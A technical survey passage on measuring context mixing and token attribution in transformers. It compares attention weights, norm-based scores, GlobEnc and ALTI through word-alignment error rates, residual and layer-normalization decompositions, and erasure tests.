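In the four-head model, replacing weights with norms lowers AER by 6.3 points under output-word pairing and 4.8 points under input-word pairing. Switching from output-word to input-word pairing lowers it roughly three times as much, by 17.9 points for weights and 16.4 for norms.

Kobayashi and colleagues compare these figures with those of two statistical programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0), which learn which words correspond from how often they occur together in translated text. In the four-head model, only norms with input-word pairing do better than fast_align, and no combination does better than GIZA++.

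The split is more even with eight heads. Norms improve on weights by 12.4 points under input-word pairing, while weights gain 10.6 points from the change of pairing. Weights also gave much less consistent results in this setting, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points across the five runs, compared with 1.9 for norms.

All these results come from the layer that did best against the gold alignment, and the choice of layer matters a lot. When Kobayashi and colleagues averaged the AER over all layers of the four-head model, it was at least 60 for both scores and both pairings. Norms can be used to choose a layer without gold links. Choosing the layer with the largest average norm also gives an AER of 25.0 under input-word pairing, but it gives 83.0 under output-word pairing.

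Kobayashi and colleagues leave that contrast for future work. A likely explanation is that the largest norms occur in an early layer, where cross-attention picks out the translation of the input word. The links from that layer would then align the input word correctly but not the output word.

### Good alignments from weights alone

Chen and colleagues proposed the same input-word pairing in the same year, but used only attention weights. For German to English, their AER fell from 33.3 with output-word pairing to 20.9 with input-word pairing. Kobayashi and colleagues got a worse AER of 25.0 using norms, with the same corpus and network configuration.

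They also found that AER differed sharply between layers. With input-word pairing, it was 31.5, 22.7 and 20.9 in layers 1 to 3, but 55.7, 80.5 and 81.5 in layers 4 to 6. To choose a layer without gold links, they trained a second model to translate in the opposite direction and picked the two layers, one from each model, whose alignments agreed best. This selected layer 3 in both models, which was also the best layer on the test set. Merging the links from the two directions lowered AER to 17.9, about the same as the 17.8 that GIZA++ achieved when its links were merged in the same way.

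Chen and colleagues compared their method with a gradient-based method (36.4) and one that masks each source word in turn (38.1). Both alternatives used output-word pairing, so the comparison does not show that weights measure contributions better than gradients or masking do.

The two teams' results for attention weights may differ partly because they treated `</s>` differently. Kobayashi and colleagues kept the token as a candidate and suspected that earlier studies had removed it. In the translation model, `</s>` often receives heavy attention, as [SEP] does in BERT, but its transformed value vector is short.

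Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, examined this in the same kind of model. The value vectors of `</s>` had lengths close to zero in every head they plotted. The token that plays this part can vary with the random seed, and in one of their five training runs it was the final full stop. They then set the attention weights on both tokens to zero and extracted alignments from the remaining weights:

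| Score | AER, output word | AER, input word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention weights, final tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |

Ignoring two tokens helped at least as much as measuring the length of every vector. Most of the improvement from norms in this test may therefore come from discounting the end of the sentence, and little from finer differences between ordinary words. Any advantage of the masked weights over the norms is small, given standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.5 points.

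The same caution applies to a later comparison by Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, which measured AER in layer 5 with output-word pairing, again over five seeds. Attention weights gave 47.7 and norms gave 41.4. Norms that also account for the residual connection and layer normalization gave 42.5, so the more complete decomposition brought no improvement. Their own score, which depends on how close a token's contribution vector lies to the block's output, gave 38.8. This was the best of the four, but only half a point better than plain weights with the final tokens masked. Ferrando and colleagues note that their score filters out nearly all the contribution from `</s>`.

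### Word aligners in 2025 and 2026

Word alignment is still useful for tasks such as transferring labels from one language to another and finding omissions in translations. The leading aligners no longer rely on a translation model's cross-attention, and most instead compare the vectors that a multilingual encoder computes for the words of the two sentences. *OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the similarity of every pair of tokens, turns the similarities into probabilities in both directions, and keeps the pairs whose probabilities both exceed a threshold.

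They tested several aligners on 208 of the 508 sentence pairs in the German–English gold data that the studies above use. The other 300 pairs served as training data, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Aligner | Basis | AER |
|---|---|---|
| fast_align | Word statistics | 27.0 |
| GIZA++ | Word statistics | 20.6 |
| SimAlign | Encoder vectors, no further training | 16.6 |
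| AwesomeAlign | Encoder tuned on translated text | 13.3 |
| OmniAlign | Encoder tuned on translated text and human-labeled links | 11.0 |
| BinaryAlign | Encoder trained on human-labeled links for one language pair | 7.8 |

BinaryAlign's low alignment error rate (AER) depends on conditions close to its training data. When Yang and colleagues joined Chinese–English test sentences into longer texts, BinaryAlign's AER rose from 4.8 for single sentences to 22.8 for five at a time, while OmniAlign's stayed at about 8.6.

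Large language models can also align words, by writing out the links as text. *Improving Word Alignment Using Semi-Supervised Learning* (Miao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human-labeled links and reached an AER of 11.93 on German–English. Adding sentence pairs labeled automatically by an encoder improved this to 7.66. A much smaller encoder trained with extra data of the same kind did slightly better, at 7.27.

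Prompting without fine-tuning works less well. In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini one worked example and asked for all the alignment links at once. In six other language pairs, AER ranged from 17.9 to 62.8 percent on single sentences and exceeded 93 percent on whole documents. They tested only this small model, so larger ones may do better.

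Translation models are still used for word alignment. *TransAlign* (2025) aligns words with the encoder of NLLB, a translation model covering 200 languages. It scored an average of 80.0 on transferring word labels between languages, against 78.7 for AccAlign, an aligner built on a multilingual sentence encoder. That comparison covered only languages that both underlying models had seen in training.

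### Alignment as evidence of faithfulness

Ferrando and Costa-jussà's main objection to judging explanations by alignment error rate (AER) is that a translation model can usefully rely on words that are not translations of the word it predicts. A gold alignment covers only the source sentence, not the target prefix.

One of their examples contains the phrase "ladies and gentlemen". To see where each prediction came from, they added slight random noise to the embeddings of the source or the prefix and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. The prefix, especially the word "ladies", contributed heavily to "gentlemen". When the model predicts "gentlemen", cross-attention goes mostly to the tokens at the end of the source sentence. AER counts the missing link to "Kollegen" as an error, but an explanation that attributes little of the prediction to any German word could be correct.

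Such cases are common. Under output-word pairing, 60.6 percent of the alignment errors in the best layer fell into categories where an English word is linked to a final token, compared with 38.7 percent under input-word pairing. Among prepositions and similar words, 49.1 percent gave more than half of their attention to the final tokens, compared with 6.8 percent of numerals. The preceding English often determines a preposition, as "thanking" determines "for", but a number usually has to come from the German sentence.

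Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention to these tokens is informative even though it produces bad alignments. A large weight on them means that little information enters from the source at that step. The weights can therefore help explain a prediction in the same cases where they count as errors under AER.

Input-word pairing makes the problem worse. It has the best AER, but it shows how well the decoder matches the word it has just received with the source, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out that this explains less about the next prediction. For example, the link a–ein is a correct alignment, but it does not explain why the model then predicts "student".

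A low AER is still some evidence that a method reveals what the model learned. Chen and colleagues trained their translation model without alignment labels, so the links they recovered from its weights must reflect correspondences it had learned. The model also has to rely mostly on the source to predict many content words, so a method that never linked "student" to "Schüler" in any layer would be hard to trust. Ferrando and colleagues use AER to evaluate their own score, but they state that faithful explanations and human-like alignments do not imply each other.

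BinaryAlign has by far the lowest alignment error rate (AER) in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, but it does not use the translation model's internals, so its links cannot explain how that model produced its predictions. A low AER is therefore evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, not of faithfulness to the model.

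## Residual connections and layer normalization in measures of context mixing

The scores that Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in 2020 measure only the output of the attention heads. A BERT layer then adds the token's own vector through the residual connection and normalizes the sum. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, published by the same group in 2021, extends the method to both steps. By this measure, other tokens account for only about 19 percent of an attention block's output in BERT-base, compared with 97 percent when measured by attention weights.

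### Splitting layer normalization among tokens

The vector $u$ that enters the normalization at position $i$ is a sum with one part per token. The part of another token $j$ is what the heads read from it. The part of token $i$ itself also includes its old vector $x_i$, which arrives through the residual connection:

$$u = \sum_j u_j, \qquad u_j = \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j) \;\; (j \neq i), \qquad u_i = \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,i} f^h(x_i) + x_i$$

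The mean entry $m(u)$ of a sum is the sum of the parts' means, so each part can have its own mean subtracted. The standard deviation $s(u)$ does not split this way. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore compute it once, from the complete vector, and divide every part by the same number:

$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = \sum_j g_u(u_j) + \beta, \qquad g_u(u_j) = \frac{u_j - m(u_j)}{s(u)} \odot \gamma$$

The learned shift $\beta$ belongs to no token, and they leave it out of the scores.

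The parts in this decomposition and $\beta$ add up exactly to the block's output, but each part still depends on the others because they all affect the standard deviation it is divided by. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1 everywhere and that, before normalization, a token's own part is (7, −7, 0, 0) and the other tokens together add (0, 0, 1, −1). The sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so the token's own part becomes (1.4, −1.4, 0, 0). If the other tokens add (0, 0, 7, −7) instead, the standard deviation rises to 7 and the same own part becomes (1, −1, 0, 0).

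The attention weights create a similar dependence, because the softmax computes each weight from the keys of all the tokens. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) give the same warning about a related decomposition in *How to Dissect a Muppet*. Its terms add up to the output, but their scaling factors depend on earlier vectors. An exact sum for one run of the model therefore does not predict the output of a run in which one token is different.

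### The context-mixing ratio

To compare what a position takes from other tokens with what it keeps of its own, Kobayashi and colleagues define the context-mixing ratio:

$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i} g_u(u_j)\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i} g_u(u_j)\big\| + \big\|g_u(u_i)\big\|}$$

In the first version of the example, the other tokens' part is (0, 0, 0.2, −0.2) after normalization, with a length of 0.28. The token's own part has a length of 1.98, so the ratio is 12.5 percent. The ratio was the same before normalization, because dividing both parts by 5 doesn't change it. Normalization can change the ratio only by subtracting the means or scaling by $\gamma$. For instance, if $\gamma$ halves the last two entries, the ratio drops to 6.7 percent.

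The group computed the ratio in several ways on the 992 Wikipedia sequences from their earlier study, this time with some tokens masked. The table shows the ratios as percentages, averaged over tokens and layers.

| Basis of the ratio | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | BERT-tiny | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 | 94.1 | 97.4 |
| Norms of weighted vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 | 90.4 | 87.0 |
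| Attention weights, equal split with residual | 48.6 | 47.9 | 47.1 | 48.7 |
| Norms, with the actual residual vector | 22.3 | 19.6 | 37.8 | 19.1 |
| Norms, with residual and normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 | 37.3 | 14.9 |

The figures near 48 percent result from rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection count equally, which limits the ratio to at most 50 percent. Using the actual residual vector makes by far the largest difference, lowering the norm-based ratio in BERT-base from 85.2 to 22.3 percent.

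The average ratio for BERT-base is stable. Across 25 versions trained with different random seeds, the mean was 17.5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.4. On three other datasets, the original model's average was between 18.3 and 18.6 percent. The ratio varies much more between individual tokens, from 1.3 to 61.3 percent in the Wikipedia text.

BERT models with more layers tend to mix less in each layer. The mixing ratio is 37.3 percent with two layers, about 27 percent with four and 14.9 percent with 24. Larger BERT models usually have longer vectors too, but BERT-small and BERT-medium both use vectors with 512 entries, and the ratio still falls from 27.2 percent in BERT-small, which has four layers, to 18.7 percent in BERT-medium, which has eight. RoBERTa is an exception, since RoBERTa-large has twice as many layers as RoBERTa-base but a higher ratio (19.7 percent against 16.2 percent).

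### Why attention adds so little

If the attention output were about as long as the vector it joins, the ratio would be close to 50 percent. It is far lower, so the attention output must be much shorter. Kobayashi and colleagues see two causes. Heads put much of their weight on tokens with short transformed value vectors, such as [SEP], and the value and output matrices may also shrink vectors in general. To estimate the shrinkage, they combine the matrices of all heads into one map, assuming that every head assigns the same weights, and calculate how much this map stretches a random vector with $d$ entries:

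$$\frac{\|f(x)\|}{\|x\|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sigma_k^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$ are the factors by which the map stretches $d$ perpendicular directions. The average factor over layers is 0.88 for BERT-base and 0.80 for BERT-large, so their matrices shrink vectors slightly. For BERT-tiny it is 1.86, so its matrices lengthen them. Shrinkage by the matrices cannot be the general explanation for low mixing ratios. It fits the ratios of these three models, but RoBERTa-base has a factor of 1.30 and mixes only 16.2 percent.

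The low ratio may explain why researchers had been able to replace the learned attention patterns of many heads with uniform ones with almost no loss of accuracy. It is also consistent with how BERT is trained. Most tokens in its training text are not masked, and at those positions the model mainly has to reproduce the word it was given. At masked positions it needs the context, and the ratio there is higher, at 19 to 30 percent in the middle and deep layers compared with 15 to 20 percent for tokens overall.

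In BERT-base, common words take in relatively more context than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its ratio is −0.54, or −0.84 without the normalization step. Kobayashi and colleagues compare this with older methods of representing a sentence, which give less weight to common words because such words carry little information. The pattern appears only in the larger models. The correlation is −0.71 in BERT-large, but close to zero in BERT-medium and positive in the three smallest models.

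### Context that the residual connection already carries

Mohebbi and colleagues object in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that the ratio counts everything in the residual vector as the token's own, although from the second layer on that vector already contains information from other tokens. A low ratio therefore means that one layer adds little new context, but the vector may still consist mostly of context from earlier layers.

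A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that every layer of BERT-base replaces 18.8 percent of each vector with material from other positions. After 12 layers, the share that has stayed at its original position throughout is

$$(1 - 0.188)^{12} \approx 0.08$$

The same calculation gives 0.39 for BERT-tiny, which has two layers, and 0.02 for BERT-large, which has 24. So BERT-large mixes the least per layer but the most overall. These results are approximate because the calculation treats norms as proportions, as rollout does, and uses one average ratio for all layers.

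Mickus and colleagues split BERT's vectors by component instead of by token, and their results also suggest that little of the original word remains by the end. They write the vector at each position as

$$e = i + h + f + c$$

where $i$ comes from the input embedding, $h$ from all the attention blocks so far, $f$ from all the feed-forward networks, and $c$ from the bias terms and the means that layer normalization subtracts. Each term includes the rescaling by every later normalization. Because the feed-forward output stays whole as a term of its own, the non-linear step inside the network causes no difficulty. They measure the share of a term $t$ by how far it extends along the complete vector:

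$$\mu(e,t) = \frac{e \cdot t}{\|e\|^2}$$

The four shares always sum to 1, whereas norms would not. In BERT-base, on 10,000 sentences from the European Parliament, the input term dominates at first but makes up only 4.5 percent of the last layer's vector. The attention term averages no more than 30 percent in any layer, while the feed-forward term makes up at least 40 percent in most layers. The bias term, which the context-mixing ratio leaves out, reaches 23 percent of the final output.

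Mickus and colleagues take the small attention term as a reason to make attention less central to explanations. But feed-forward networks process vectors that already contain context, so a large feed-forward term does not mean that context matters little.

The size of a term is also a poor guide to its usefulness. Given only the attention term, BERT's output layer recovered 39.6 percent of the target words in BERT's training task, compared with 1.4 percent when given only the larger feed-forward term. The feed-forward and bias terms together gave 48.8 percent, and all four terms gave 57.3 percent. In a test of distinguishing word senses, classifiers trained on the attention term alone did slightly better than those trained on the complete vector (66.7 percent correct against 66.0).

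Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, examined whether such measurements carry over from one model to another. They trained a Russian–English translation model three times with different seeds, along with three models that translate from larger groups of languages, and tracked the length and direction of each term in the decoder during training. The three Russian–English models often differed from each other as much as from the models with other training data. Splitting the terms by component also led to different conclusions about what the models had in common than splitting them by source and target input. The context-mixing ratio was much more stable across BERT's 25 seeds, but that ratio is a single average over many tokens and layers.

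### GlobEnc and the second normalization

The 2021 scores leave out the feed-forward network and the layer normalization after it. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the norm-based score to the end of the layer and then combines the scores across layers with rollout.

They split the second normalization by the same rule as the first. They could not split the feed-forward network, because of its non-linear step, so they leave its output out of the tokens' parts. If $z_{i\leftarrow j}$ is token $j$'s part after the first normalization and $z_i^{+}$ is the complete vector that enters the second, token $j$'s part of the layer's output is approximately

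$$x_{i\leftarrow j} \approx \frac{z_{i\leftarrow j} - m(z_{i\leftarrow j})}{s(z_i^{+})} \odot \gamma$$

The feed-forward network still affects the result through the standard deviation $s(z_i^{+})$, but this is the same for every token that contributes to position $i$, so it cannot change their ranking within one layer. Because GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward output, its parts no longer add up to the true output. This makes it an approximation, whereas the 2021 decomposition was exact.

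To test the method, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and hate speech (HateXplain). They took each input token's rollout score for [CLS], the position that the classifier reads. They compared these scores with gradient saliency, which multiplies each token's input embedding by the gradient of the correct class's score and takes the length of the result. The table shows the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

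| Score combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, equal split with residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, equal split with residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, residual and first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
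| GlobEnc: norms, residual and both normalizations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The residual connection matters even for methods that don't use norms. Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight. Replacing this equal split with mixing ratios from GlobEnc raises the correlation for plain attention weights on SST-2 from −0.24 to 0.19. For norm-based scores, using the actual residual vector raises the correlation from 0.44 to 0.73.

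The agreement collapses when only the first normalization is included and recovers once the second is added. Including both rather than neither improves the correlation by 0.03 to 0.06, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.12 between examples on SST-2. The collapse also occurs in BERT-large and in ELECTRA, another encoder, where including both normalizations improves the correlation by 0.03 to 0.14.

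Modarressi and colleagues also compared single-layer scores, without rollout, with gradients between each layer's input and output vectors. The version with only the first normalization again agreed much less with the gradients, so rollout does not cause the collapse. They ran this check on only 256 examples because the gradients took about two hours to compute, compared with five seconds for all the other scores.

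They attribute this to the learned scales. In each normalization, a few entries of $\gamma$ lie at least three standard deviations from the mean. In the layers of BERT-base, these outliers tend to have opposite effects in the two normalizations, so the second partly undoes the distortion from the first. A method that includes only the first normalization therefore leaves out this correction.

Suppose token A's part is (1, 3) and token B's is (2, 1), so A's is longer (3.2 against 2.2). If the first normalization multiplies the first entry by 5, the parts become (5, 3) and (10, 1), and B's is now longer (10.0 against 5.8). If the second normalization multiplies the same entry by 0.2, the parts return to their original values and A's is longer again. The example ignores the feed-forward network and the division by the standard deviation. Modarressi and colleagues measured the opposing scales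 and speculate that these scales cause the collapse, but did not test this.

If they are right, the context-mixing ratio of 18.8 percent in BERT-base may also be distorted, because it describes the vector between the two normalizations. The 22.3 percent figure avoids this problem because it excludes normalization. Both are far below the 50 percent that rollout assumes.

Other evaluations are less favorable to GlobEnc. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, who score tokens by distance instead of norm, found that the second layer normalization hardly matters. Agreement with gradients is also a disputed test. On a grammatical agreement task, Mohebbi and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01) between GlobEnc's scores and blank-out scores in pretrained BERT.

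### Pre-LN models and current decoders

Most current language models are pre-LN decoders, which makes the calculation for one layer simpler. The attention block's result is

$$x_i + \sum_j \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_j)\big)$$

and no normalization acts on the sum, so there is nothing to split. The splitting rule becomes necessary again when a method traces contributions back to the input tokens, because each $x_j$ is then itself a sum that the next block normalizes. Many of these models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. The rule works in the same way, with the mean left out.

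Post-LN keeps the length of the residual stream vector bounded, whereas pre-LN does not (*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, 2026). In pre-LN models such as Pythia and Qwen, the vector grows longer with depth because each block adds to it (*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, 2026). An attention output of a given length therefore changes the vector's direction less in a late layer than in an early one.

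In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems and divided the length of each block's output by the length of the residual stream it joins. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. A model could compensate for the growth of the stream with larger weights in later layers, but most training methods penalize large weights.

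This measure differs from the context-mixing ratio because the attention output also includes the position's own contribution. An intervention by Csordás and colleagues gives more direct evidence about context. When they skipped a layer in the second half of the model at earlier positions only, the computations at later positions barely changed, except for some layers at the very top. Skipping layers in the first half had much larger effects. The second half still mattered for predicting the next token at the current position, so a layer can be important even when it passes little information between tokens.

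If attention's relative contribution varies this much between layers, rollout's fixed split must be wrong for decoders too. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace it with a share $\lambda_\ell$ that they estimate for each layer from the model's own vectors:

$$\hat{A}^\ell = \lambda_\ell\, A^\ell + (1-\lambda_\ell)\, I$$

The share has a large effect on how far influence drifts towards early tokens. In the earlier example of a two-token decoder, where the second token always gives weight 0.6 to the first, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the first token's influence after 12 layers from about 99 to 52 percent:

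$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.6)^{12} \approx 0.52$$

Herasimchyk and colleagues proved a general version of this result under assumptions that keep the attention weights away from zero. In an infinitely deep decoder, all the influence ends up on the first token if the shares $\lambda_\ell$ add up to infinity, as they do when every layer has the same positive share. If their sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence.

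They also compared the predicted influence of each position with influence measured by gradients and by blanking out tokens, in 30 combinations of model and dataset that included Qwen3 models. They measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much influence would have to move, and how far, to turn one profile into the other. The average distance was 0.62 for rollout without a residual connection and 0.09 with the estimated shares. The estimated shares also reduced the distance by roughly 85 percent compared with a fixed share of one half, so in these decoders an equal split was hardly better than ignoring the residual connection. Because the comparison concerns average influence by position across many texts, it does not show that the method ranks the individual words of a particular input correctly.

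## Scoring one vector's share of a sum with norms, projections and distances

Norm-based scores measure the length of a contribution vector and ignore its direction. Two vectors of the same length therefore get the same score, even if one adds to the output and the other cancels part of it. Projections and distances take direction into account. A projection measures how far a vector extends along the output, and a distance measures how close the vector comes to the output. These rules can give very different shares for the same sum. In tests on BERT and current language models, rules that include direction have identified important tokens better than norms.

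### Three rules applied to one sum

Suppose three tokens add the vectors A = (3, 0), B = (−2, 0) and C = (0, 1), so the output is $y$ = (1, 1). If $c_j$ is the contribution vector of token $j$, its share under each rule is

$$\text{norm: } \frac{\|c_j\|}{\sum_k \|c_k\|} \qquad \text{projection: } \frac{y \cdot c_j}{\|y\|^2} \qquad \text{distance: } \frac{\max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - c_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - c_k\|_1)}$$

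Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length, or L2 norm, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The distance rule comes from the ALTI method.

| Rule | A = (3, 0) | B = (−2, 0) | C = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Projection | 150% | −100% | 50% |
| Distance (ALTI) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The norm of a contribution vector is the distance the output would move if that vector were removed and the others stayed the same. Its weakness is that it ignores cancellation between vectors. A and B together add only (1, 0), which is no longer than C, yet they account for 83 percent of the summed norms. If A and B were pieces of the same word, adding their vectors before taking the norm would reduce the word's share to 50 percent.

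Projections avoid this problem. The shares of A and B add up to 50 percent, the same as the share of their sum, and all the shares always add up to 100 percent. A share measures how much of the output's length, in the output's own direction, comes from one vector. Mickus and colleagues used this rule to divide BERT's vectors among its components. Mickus and Vázquez point out that it equals the vector's relative length multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the output:

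$$\frac{y \cdot c_j}{\|y\|^2} = \frac{\|c_j\|}{\|y\|}\,\cos(y, c_j)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. B's share is negative because B makes the output shorter.

Shares above 100 percent or below zero are hard to read as proportions, and rollout, which passes proportions from layer to layer, cannot use them directly. Shares also become extreme when vectors nearly cancel. If the sum consists of (3, 0) and (−2.9, 0), their shares are 3,000 and −2,900 percent. A vector at right angles to the output gets a share of zero, even if it changes the output's direction. For example, (1, −1) has no projection on the output (1, 1), but without it the output would be (0, 2).

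The distance rule measures how closely one vector alone would reproduce the output. Since $y - c_j$ is the sum of all the other vectors, a token scores high when that sum is small. C's L1 distance from the output is 1, which is less than the output's L1 norm of 2, so C gets a positive score. A and B are at distances 3 and 4, so both get zero. The distance rule resembles sufficiency in an erasure test, where only the top-ranked tokens are kept, while the norm resembles comprehensiveness, where those tokens are removed.

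The L1 distance is a sum over entries, so each entry can be considered separately. As an entry of $c_j$ moves from zero towards the matching entry of $y$, the score rises by the same amount. The score falls if the entry goes past that value or has the wrong sign. A vector can therefore lose its share by being too large. For example, if (3, 3) and (−2, −2) add up to (1, 1), the first vector scores zero because it is too far from the output, even though it points in exactly the same direction. The second also scores zero, so the rule cannot assign any shares.

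If no entry of any vector has the opposite sign to the matching entry of the output, the entries don't cancel, and none is larger in magnitude than the output's. Each vector's ALTI share is then its share of the total L1 length, so ALTI gives different shares from the L1 norm only when some entries have opposite signs.

### A few very large entries

Every rule also has to combine hundreds of entries into one number, and some entries in transformer vectors are far larger than the rest. Suppose one token adds a single entry of 10 and another adds 25 entries of 1, all in different places. Their shares depend heavily on whether the rule squares the entries:

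| Rule | One entry of 10 | 25 entries of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 67% | 33% |
| Projection | 80% | 20% |
| ALTI with Euclidean distance | 84% | 16% |
| ALTI with L1 distance | 29% | 71% |

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied such entries in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which all use vectors of 768 entries. They measured the cosine between random pairs of token vectors, then removed the entry that contributed most to it and measured again. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the old ones, so a single entry had almost entirely determined which tokens looked similar. Results were similar with Euclidean distance.

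Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the models relied on these entries to the same degree by setting each entry to zero in turn and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The entries that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. This mismatch is a reason to distrust rules that square the entries. But the study used complete token vectors, and the parts of a decomposed vector may have different outliers.

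Newer models still have outliers, to varying degrees. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest entry accounts for about 9 percent of the variance on average, ranging from 1 to 17 percent across models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in OLMo-1124-7B.

### How ALTI works

Ferrando and colleagues proposed ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. ALTI keeps the contribution vectors from the 2021 decomposition of BERT's attention block, which includes the residual connection and the first layer normalization, and changes only how they are scored.

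They give two reasons for no longer using Euclidean norms. First, the contribution vectors vary a lot in direction. On 500 SST-2 sentences, the block's output vectors all pointed in similar directions, but the contribution vectors were much more spread out, especially in early layers. The second reason is the outlier problem, since squaring gives the largest entries even more weight.

For each position $i$, ALTI then takes four steps:

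1. Measure the L1 distance between the block's output and each token's contribution vector, $d_{i,j} = \|y_i - c_{i,j}\|_1$. This is also called the Manhattan distance.
2. Subtract the distance from the output's L1 length, and replace negative results with zero.
3. Divide by the sum of these scores, so that each position's scores add up to 1.
4. Put the scores into a matrix $C^\ell$ for each layer and multiply the matrices, as in rollout: $R^L = C^L C^{L-1} \cdots C^1$.

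Steps 2 and 3 produce scores that rollout can use as proportions. In ALTI, each token's contribution to its own position already includes the actual residual vector, so rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection is unnecessary.

For a classification model, the result is the row of $R^L$ for [CLS], the position the classifier reads. ALTI leaves out the classifier, so it cannot give separate scores for the "positive" and "negative" classes. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks.

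### Erasure tests of ALTI

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Three of the four datasets were for sentiment classification: SST-2, which has short sentences, and IMDB and Yelp, which have longer film and business reviews. The fourth tested subject–verb agreement. The model is given a sentence with its verb masked and must predict whether the verb is singular or plural, which can depend on a subject several words away.

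They removed between 5 and 50 percent of the tokens and computed comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). They compared ALTI with other methods, including integrated gradients, which adds up gradients at small steps from a baseline input, here made of mask tokens, to the real input. The table gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency for BERT.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Agreement |
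|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Gradient × input | 0.199 / 0.080 | 0.197 / 0.056 | 0.081 / 0.104 | 0.279 / 0.149 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

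ALTI had the best comprehensiveness in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. It also had the best sufficiency in each, apart from a tie with a version of integrated gradients for BERT on Yelp. The size of its comprehensiveness lead on Yelp is somewhat uncertain because the paper's two tables give 0.255 and 0.221 for the same score, but either would be the highest.

GlobEnc did well in earlier tests by Modarressi and colleagues, but they judged it by its agreement with gradient × input, the gradient measure in the table. On SST-2, that measure reaches a comprehensiveness of only 0.199, so even perfect agreement with it would have left GlobEnc far behind ALTI in this test.

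ALTI differs from norm-based analysis in two ways: it uses distances instead of norms, and L1 instead of Euclidean lengths. Ferrando and colleagues tested the changes separately, combining each score across layers with rollout. These are the comprehensiveness scores for BERT:

| Score | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.082 | 0.273 |
| Euclidean distance to output | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.212 | 0.374 |
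| L1 distance to output | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.221 | 0.372 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing norms with distances. Switching from Euclidean to L1 distance also improved comprehensiveness in 11 of the 12 combinations, but usually by much less. The gain was larger in RoBERTa (0.266 against 0.203 on IMDB) than in BERT. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's vectors point in less similar directions. They did not try a plain L1 norm, so the results do not show how much norms would improve if they handled outliers better.

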